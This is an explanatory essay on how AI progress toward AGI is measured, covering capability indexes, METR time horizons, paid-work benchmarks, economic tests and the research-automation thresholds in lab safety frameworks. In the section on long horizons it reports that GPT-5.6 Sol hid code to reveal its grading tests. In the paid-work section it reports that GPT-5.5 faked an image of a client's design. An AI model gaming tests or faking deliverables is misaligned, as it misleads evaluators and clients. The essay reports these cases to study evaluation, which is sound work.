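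Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive functions category. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon explains how he and a partner built it. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

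That failure is instructive, but the human comparison used five testers, who found even the harder battle games trivial, while the framework calls for a large representative sample. zxsimon also acknowledges that he has not shown that the games predict how a model does at practical work. Psychologists have decades of evidence connecting human test scores with success at work, but he notes that little such evidence exists for language models. DeepMind agrees that researchers still have to establish the connection.

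The judging was controversial too. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, and that commenters on the forum Hacker News accused another prizewinner of submitting AI-written work. The complaint is that the judges had not looked closely enough, and the framework calls for independent checks on its tests, though an AI-written test could still be good.

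In November, DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, the test on which leading models miscounted mugs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that DeepMind also launched another contest, worth $50,000, for tasks that leading models still fail. The exam asks the same questions repeatedly, which addresses a problem described in the framework, that a model can give very different answers to the same task, but it doesn't give a profile of the ten faculties. The contests have produced useful parts of the plan, but DeepMind's percentages need the large human sample to be meaningful, and a contest for test designers was unlikely to supply it.

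### An index with no finish line

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 existing benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale without relying on an account of what a human mind consists of. Because benchmarks saturate quickly, an old model and a new one often have scores on different benchmarks. They can still be compared if a model released between them has scores on both sets.

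The method gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

which is an S-shaped curve. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the actual scores as closely as possible. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%. A model at 180 should score 98% and one at 190 should score 99%, so by then the benchmark hardly separates them and harder ones have to do the work.

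Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 100 therefore does not mean human level, and no score marks AGI. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert the numbers back into expected scores on each benchmark, which makes them less abstract.

Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score within days. According to Epoch AI, the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A line with that slope starting at o1-mini's 137 that month would have reached about 167 when Fable 5.2 came out, so the model was roughly six months ahead of the trend. A line starting at o3's 147 in April 2025 would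 have reached about 169, making the lead about four months. The error ranges for those older models were three to five points wide, so small differences between leading models mean little.

The index is the most useful of the three measures for judging whether progress is speeding up. It doesn't stop at human level, and nobody has to choose weights for memory and mathematics by hand. But the choice of benchmarks also affects how much each ability counts. Developers and academics have built many tests of mathematics and programming but few of attention or social cognition, so the index has few such tests to draw on. Its single number also hides an uneven profile even more than an average of ten scores does, although Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering.

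People could take some of the 41 benchmarks, and the same method could estimate their ability to give the scale a human reference point. But a single scale assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. Most adults can count mugs in a photograph but can't do research mathematics, while some leading models are better at the mathematics than at the counting, so one scale couldn't predict both results for both groups.

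## Measuring the length of task an AI can finish

A score of 174 on Epoch AI's index means little to someone who hasn't seen the other scores. Hours and weeks are familiar units, so some researchers rate AI by how long the tasks it can finish would take a skilled person.

### A time limit for the experts

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) argued that treating AGI as a single threshold makes less sense the closer AI gets to it. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if, with no time limit of its own, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* per task on most cognitive tasks.

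| Time the experts get | Examples of tasks on which AI must beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Taking exams, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Developing an app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system |
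| 1 year | Basically everything |

Ngo stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always divide longer projects into parts. He defines superintelligence by a number of people as well as a length of time, and typically means a system that could outperform all eight billion of us working together for a year. He considered the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs that were close to being one-minute AGIs. In the comments he made a "very haphazard" guess that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, which means doubling about every five and a half months.

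One commenter objected that what a person does during a month-long task matters more than how long it takes. Summarizing a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, the commenter said, and AI might soon be able to do it. The commenter had also spent a month or two working out how to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and by the end could judge a proposed change almost instantly. Ngo replied that a fair test would have the AI do the month of research rather than answer the quick question at the end. He agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. Whether length is a good measure of difficulty depends largely on whether he is right.

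### From timed people to a curve

Measuring *t*-AGI would require a list of cognitive tasks and a rule for what counts as "most", which DeepMind's grid also lacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem by choosing a much narrower set of tasks. Its "time horizon", introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The AI only has to complete the task, not do it better than a person.

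METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. If *H* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

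1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

where *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% time horizon.

A week after GPT-6 Astra's launch, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gave the model a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole logistic curve, on which the odds of finishing a task of *t* minutes are (720/*t*)^*k*. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so (720/70)^*k* equals 4, and *k* is about 0.59.

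| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 18 minutes | 90% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, so asking for a little more reliability shortens the horizon enormously.

The arithmetic is sound, but the two figures probably don't describe Astra. METR's log of measurements can't confirm them because it ended in May 2026, months before Astra's release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The 80% figure is also well below the 3 hours and 6 minutes that a model had reached before the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed. Huxiu may have attributed an older model's results to Astra. It also describes them as the time Astra can work independently, a misreading METR specifically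 warns against. The hours measure how long a person would need, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete.

The 20-second figure in the table is even less trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short and hard to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also ruin the result, since a perfect model would score below 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible. The formula still produces a number because it fits a single curve of fixed shape to tasks of every length, so failures on ten-hour tasks affect the prediction for 20-second ones.

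The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time is partly wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption when reanalyzing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending the curve from 70 minutes down to 20 seconds therefore means crossing a range where difficulty barely changes.

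An AI's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, but the horizon doesn't identify those tasks.

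### How fast the horizon is growing

The 2025 paper estimated a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long. In its announcement, METR (2025) suggested these results helped explain why models with superhuman test scores still didn't help much with people's daily work. The models could finish some tasks that took experts hours, but could reliably finish only tasks that took a few minutes.

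Growth has since sped up. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the paper, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

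No slowdown had appeared by November 20, 2026, when METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.

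Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated how quickly they would rise. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 and put the chance of it exceeding 40 hours, about a work week, at roughly one in five. By March she was calling her forecasts much too conservative. METR measured Astra's horizon on a different set of tasks from the one she had in mind, so it isn't directly comparable with her forecast.

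### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The estimates have become less certain as they have grown. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR labeled measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. When it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

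Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR's January set had 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Those estimates matter most for the newest models, which already finish most of the shorter tasks.

Cheating has become a problem too. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with such attempts:

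| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule for a test of useful work, because a client who asks for working software doesn't get it when the model cheats. But this rule can underestimate ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

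*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much METR's results depend on the people it times. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every analysis, because doubling every task's length would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test that and has asked METR for the data.

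The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a freelancer or new employee would. Someone who has maintained the same software for years might need a fraction of the time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Accurate times wouldn't settle how fast AI is improving, either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal units like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. In Fithian's result, for example, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate is useful for predicting the next horizon, but it doesn't show that AI's underlying ability is growing exponentially,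 because nobody has a unit for that ability.

### Other kinds of work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, while real work often has neither. The 2025 paper found that models did worse on "messier" tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be something a colleague would reject, and METR later found that models' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

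The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer, so it isn't surprising that coding has improved faster than judgment. Kapoor, who had argued alongside Narayanan that AGI is not a milestone, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed.

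Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A single model can also have more than one horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different set of tasks without letting it write out its reasoning, and estimated a 50% horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had expected such horizons to exceed only 7 minutes by 2028. "Astra's time horizon" could therefore correctly mean half an hour or a week, depending on the tasks and conditions.

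Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR also rejects that interpretation, but it is very tempting because the chart is labeled in hours of human work.

### Horizons and usefulness in real projects

In the best-known comparison with work inside companies, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimated that the horizon in real work, at 80% success, was roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The paper also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had predicted.

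Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index because METR hadn't measured all of them, which adds some uncertainty. A bigger difficulty, which he discusses, is that some real tasks may be impossible. METR checks that its tasks have solutions, but an employee can easily ask for something that the data can't support.

Suppose 17.5% of real tasks fail regardless of their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model would have to succeed at 97% of the rest, which the curve in the earlier example predicts only for tasks of about two minutes. The 80% horizon would fall from 70 minutes to about two, a factor of 33, without any change in the model's ability on the other tasks. The 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to about 6. A modest share of hopeless requests could therefore produce a gap as large as Naam's, but we can't tell how much of his gap they explain without knowing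 how often people fail at the same tasks. Naam is still right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to what an employer can safely delegate, since the employer has to deal with every failure, whatever caused it.

Tests on real work support his view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

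A model can still be useful without finishing the job by itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own work to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. This speedup is closer to what a company wants to know than a time horizon is, but the experiment covers only one task, and a computer could score that task too.

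### How long would the horizon of an AGI be?

A time horizon has no fixed endpoint at human level. METR (2026) notes a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since a system that could do anything people can do wouldn't fail just because a task was long. If so, reaching AGI would require horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite.

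But people fail more often at longer tasks too. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares a model's success curve with that of people and defines the horizon as the task length at which the model stops doing better than people do. If the two curves fall at nearly the same rate, they meet only at an extremely long task length, and a tiny change in either curve moves that point by centuries. The 444 billion minutes in the title are about 845,000 years, while a different definition can give a horizon of hours from the same data. The larger figure isn't a credible forecast of what Claude can do, but comparing AI with people who also fail is fairer than expecting it never to fail.

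People who want a date for AGI choose a task length, such as a month or a year, and extend the trend until it reaches that length. The date depends on the length chosen, the required reliability and the rate of growth. The table uses a starting 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. It assumes the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, about the same ratio as in the earlier example.

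| Chosen line | Wait if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 7 months | 14 months |
| One month at 80% | 19 months | 38 months |
| One year at 50% | 20 months | 40 months |
| One year at 80% | 32 months | 63 months |

As with AGI, the date depends on the threshold a forecaster chooses, but with a horizon that threshold is explicit. METR could test a forecast of a one-month horizon at 80% success on its tasks, provided it can build and time enough long tasks.

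Calling the chosen threshold AGI would lose that advantage. A one-month horizon on software tasks is also much less than Ngo's one-month AGI, which would have to beat experts at most cognitive tasks, including founding companies and supervising projects. METR has found no evidence that AI will reach both at the same time, and the results on its judgment tasks suggest that it won't.

Very long horizons may not have a clear meaning. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no feedback. It says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a human. Most work that takes people months requires collaboration, and clients often change the task after seeing a first draft.

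## Measuring paid work and economic effect

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. The most direct way to test part of that definition is to give AI models jobs that people were paid to do and see whether a client would accept the results. Researchers published two such tests in the fall of 2025, and the same models did far better on one than on the other.

### Freelance projects

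Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by buying samples of past work from experienced freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. Each project includes the brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, but half cost $200 or less.

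An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three judges then compare its work with the freelancer's from the point of view of a "reasonable client". The agent succeeds if most of them think its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that such a client would accept it. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds, and a nearly finished project counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The judges agreed 94% of the time, but agreement was easy because almost all the early work was plainly unacceptable.

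| Date | Leading model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 successes on 240 projects, and Opus 5.5 succeeded on one more project than GPT-6 Astra.

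Some of the early rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. The first agents had an hour per project and lacked most of the software they needed. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized their work. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same harness, so the models were improving too.

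The automation rate counts projects, while the charter refers to economic value. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by price, because it succeeded mostly on cheap ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate "autoflation", the fall in the cost of the whole set when a buyer uses AI for every project it can complete more cheaply than a person. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and AI can do the first two for $30 each. The automation rate is 67%, but the total cost falls only from $1,000 to $760, so autoflation is 24%. AI isn't always much cheaper than a person. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so an agent that used its whole budget on a $200 project would save the client $50, before the cost of checking the work.

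People still have to check the work. The center built an AI judge, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human judges scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model and seeing that it looked nothing like the picture.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses national statistics to select occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and, within each, the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and whose workers earn the most in total. Professionals from these 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a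 customer from a price list.

For 220 of GDPval's tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and a human expert, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties), and that GDPval was closer to saturation than the other tests of paid work they reviewed.

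Review time limits how much time a high win rate saves. The experts needed 404 minutes for an average task, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished its attempt in under five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person, but its win rate was only 39%. If an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task herself in the 61% of cases where the model doesn't win, her average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes her only 1.12 times as fast as before. A 60% win rate would make her about 1.5 times as fast. Even a model that always won would make her only 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes on the review. The calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake. It also leaves out the time that someone would normally spend checking a person's work, so it understates how much time AI saves.

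### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index within weeks of each other. Task length probably explains little of the gap. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects do take people longer, 29 hours on average compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and models won less often on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. AI still fails at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, yet finishes some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's method of fitting a time horizon therefore doesn't suit such a varied set of projects.

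The context that the tests supply doesn't explain the gap either. GDPval's prompts specify where to find the data and how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, but the freelance projects also come with everything the agent needs. Missing context better explains why models do worse in an office than on either test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their own organization's regular work, which requires the models to gather context themselves. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a scoring guide that gives partial credit. That is consistent with Hong's later finding that no model met the standard for an employee, because an unfinished report can still earn partial credit.

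The different grading rules should, if anything, have led to higher scores on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, work of slightly lower quality can pass if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it. On GDPval, a usable result loses if the judge prefers the human's. When OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and about half acceptable but weaker than the human's work. They preferred the model's work in the remaining 23%. If every usable result had counted as a success, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% on GDPval.

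The main reason is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that judges can assess by looking or listening, so it has many videos, 3D models and architectural drawings. The models of 2025 were much worse at these and often couldn't check what they had made. For example, one agent delivered an eight-second video to a client who had asked for eight minutes.

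Both tests exclude physical work and anything that requires talking to clients or colleagues, so neither score estimates how much of the economy's work AI can do. How much physical work it can do depends heavily on whether cost counts. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but that they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robots keep getting cheaper at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The charter's definition requires AI to "outperform" people, which could refer to either ability or cost.

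The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis objects to GDPval's sampling for a different reason. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that a test of leading models should concentrate on fields where those models matter most, such as chip design and biology, and leave out government and real estate. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to buy an expensive model, but a test of the charter's definition should include the work that AI affects least, because leaving it out would make the "most" threshold much easier to reach.

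### A million dollars or 10% growth

Mustafa Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test of whether an AI could run a business, which tests made of separate tasks can't show. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would have to design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could still approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign documents. He called an AI that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI, and thought it might be only two years away. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he still described it as the next big milestone and had added that the AI must make the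 money legally.

The test would detect an ability to plan, deal with other people and recover from mistakes in a real market. It would do so within months of an AI acquiring that ability, provided someone was willing to risk the money. But luck could produce the same result. If a reckless strategy has a 1% chance of a tenfold return and 300 agents try it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. Testers would therefore have to announce their attempts in advance and count the failures. They would also have to decide whether "make $1 million" means sales or profit, since a shop can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. Help from human supervisors could also determine whether an agent succeeds.

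A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because few people could pass. The test would also get harder as AI improved. If thousands of equally capable agents opened shops on the same site, they would undercut one another, and perhaps none would earn a tenfold return.

Satya Nadella proposed a benchmark that covers the whole world economy, which is 10% annual growth. He proposed it in *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 interview, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about Microsoft's future revenue from AI. He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, it should produce growth on that scale, and he suggested 5% after inflation for rich countries. An economy growing by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

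Growth would show that AI had become useful throughout the economy, and statistical agencies with no stake in any AI company would measure it. But it would come very late. Patwardhan and colleagues call growth a lagging indicator because AI spreads slowly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor stress. Patel thought growth of 10% would require something like AGI, in which case AGI would have arrived well before growth reached that rate.

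High growth can also come from recovery after a recession or, if nobody adjusts for inflation, from rising prices. Spending on data centers adds to GDP before anyone has used them. Nadella anticipated this when he said that growth "can't just be supply-side". Growth figures can also miss benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it, and GDP doesn't count that. Suleyman's test and Nadella's both depend on markets as well as on what AI can do, as does the $100 billion profit definition in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

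### When the work moves

Nadella also doubts that AI could ever finish automating office work. "Cognitive labor is not a static thing," he told Patel. If an AI sorts his email, he can work on the three drafts that most need his attention, and if AI takes over those, he will have something else to do. Togelius makes the same point about the whole economy. Unemployment has stayed roughly constant over the decades, he argues, because people keep finding new things to want and new work to do. Graphic designers and bank tellers have kept their job titles while most of what they do has changed.

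Price changes create a problem for any definition based on "most economically valuable work". Suppose customers spend $100 a year, $60 on paperwork and $40 on care. AI becomes better than people at all the paperwork, which is 60% of paid work, so it meets the definition. Competition then cuts the price of paperwork by 90%. Customers buy twice as much of it for $12 and spend the $48 they save on more care, at the same price as before. Paperwork is now only 12% of paid work, so the same AI no longer meets the definition.

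| | Paperwork | Care | Paperwork's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| After the price falls | $12 | $88 | 12% |
| The new quantities at the old prices | $120 | $88 | 58% |

The AI does twice as much work as before, just as well, but it no longer meets the definition because paperwork is now only 12% of what people pay for. If customers had bought more than ten times as much paperwork at the lower price, their spending on it would have risen. Nadella expects cheaper AI to increase demand for AI, as cheaper computing did, but for many things, such as tax returns, customers don't need anywhere near ten times as many.

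If the basket's tasks and prices are fixed at a given date, the AI in the example can still do 60% of it no matter how cheap paperwork becomes. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both use fixed baskets, so a higher score on either means that AI has improved or that its developers have given it better tools.

The drawback is that a fixed set of tasks becomes outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assumed a date that had passed. One task was to write an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier to do afterward. Some of the freelance projects were probably several years old when Mazeika and colleagues bought them, and the market has changed since. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as people used more AI. Clients were combining tasks in new ways,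 and AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A model could eventually complete all 240 projects after clients had stopped paying people for most of them.

Mazeika and colleagues think people may not be able to keep moving to new work forever. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs they took next, whereas an AI with general abilities might. Patel made a similar point to Nadella using the example of horses, which are still useful on some terrain but no longer do millions of jobs. Nadella replied that people have valued a narrow kind of cognitive labor for only about 200 years and could come to value other things.

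Researchers could test whether people keep finding paid work that AI can't do by collecting a new sample of paid work every year and giving the same models the new and old samples. If models do much worse on the newest sample each time, people are still finding such work. If the difference shrinks toward zero, people are running out of such work to move into.

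## Thresholds tied to a response

A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers a set response, such as stronger security, once an AI has it, whereas a record on a test of paid work obliges nobody to act. A company can plan for an AI that automates research without deciding whether that AI is AGI, just as a town can plan to evacuate when its river reaches six meters without agreeing on what counts as a flood. Toner advised people to name the change they expect. People who set a threshold also say what they will do when that change comes.

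METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one. The policies cover dangers such as help with biological weapons. The threshold for automated AI research matters most to the dispute over AGI, because such automation could bring abrupt change even if AI spreads slowly through the rest of the economy.

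### One threshold in three frameworks

The current documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it "remains the foundation" of its approach. Each company's threshold can be reached in two ways: AI becomes able to do the research, or AI progress speeds up.

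| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI ("Critical" level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Speed | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI | Use of the model leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
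| Evidence | No tests fixed in advance | Early warning tests and Google's own rate of progress | Automated tests and closer study by experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

A lab whose progress tripled would exceed Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's. Whether it met Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on what "substantially" means. Its phrase "any team" is ambiguous too. If it means at least one team, AI could reach the threshold years before it could replace every team.

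Anthropic defines its terms most carefully. Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold annual gain. A lab at double speed would therefore gain 81-fold in one year (nine times nine), not 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, so its research staff could estimate in March 2026 that AI had quadrupled their output even though the company had not reached the threshold.

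The required responses differ more than the wording does. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Its framework calls for halting development until the company has specified what those safeguards must achieve. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases such a model or uses it internally in risky ways, such as automating research. It doesn't require one before developing the model further.

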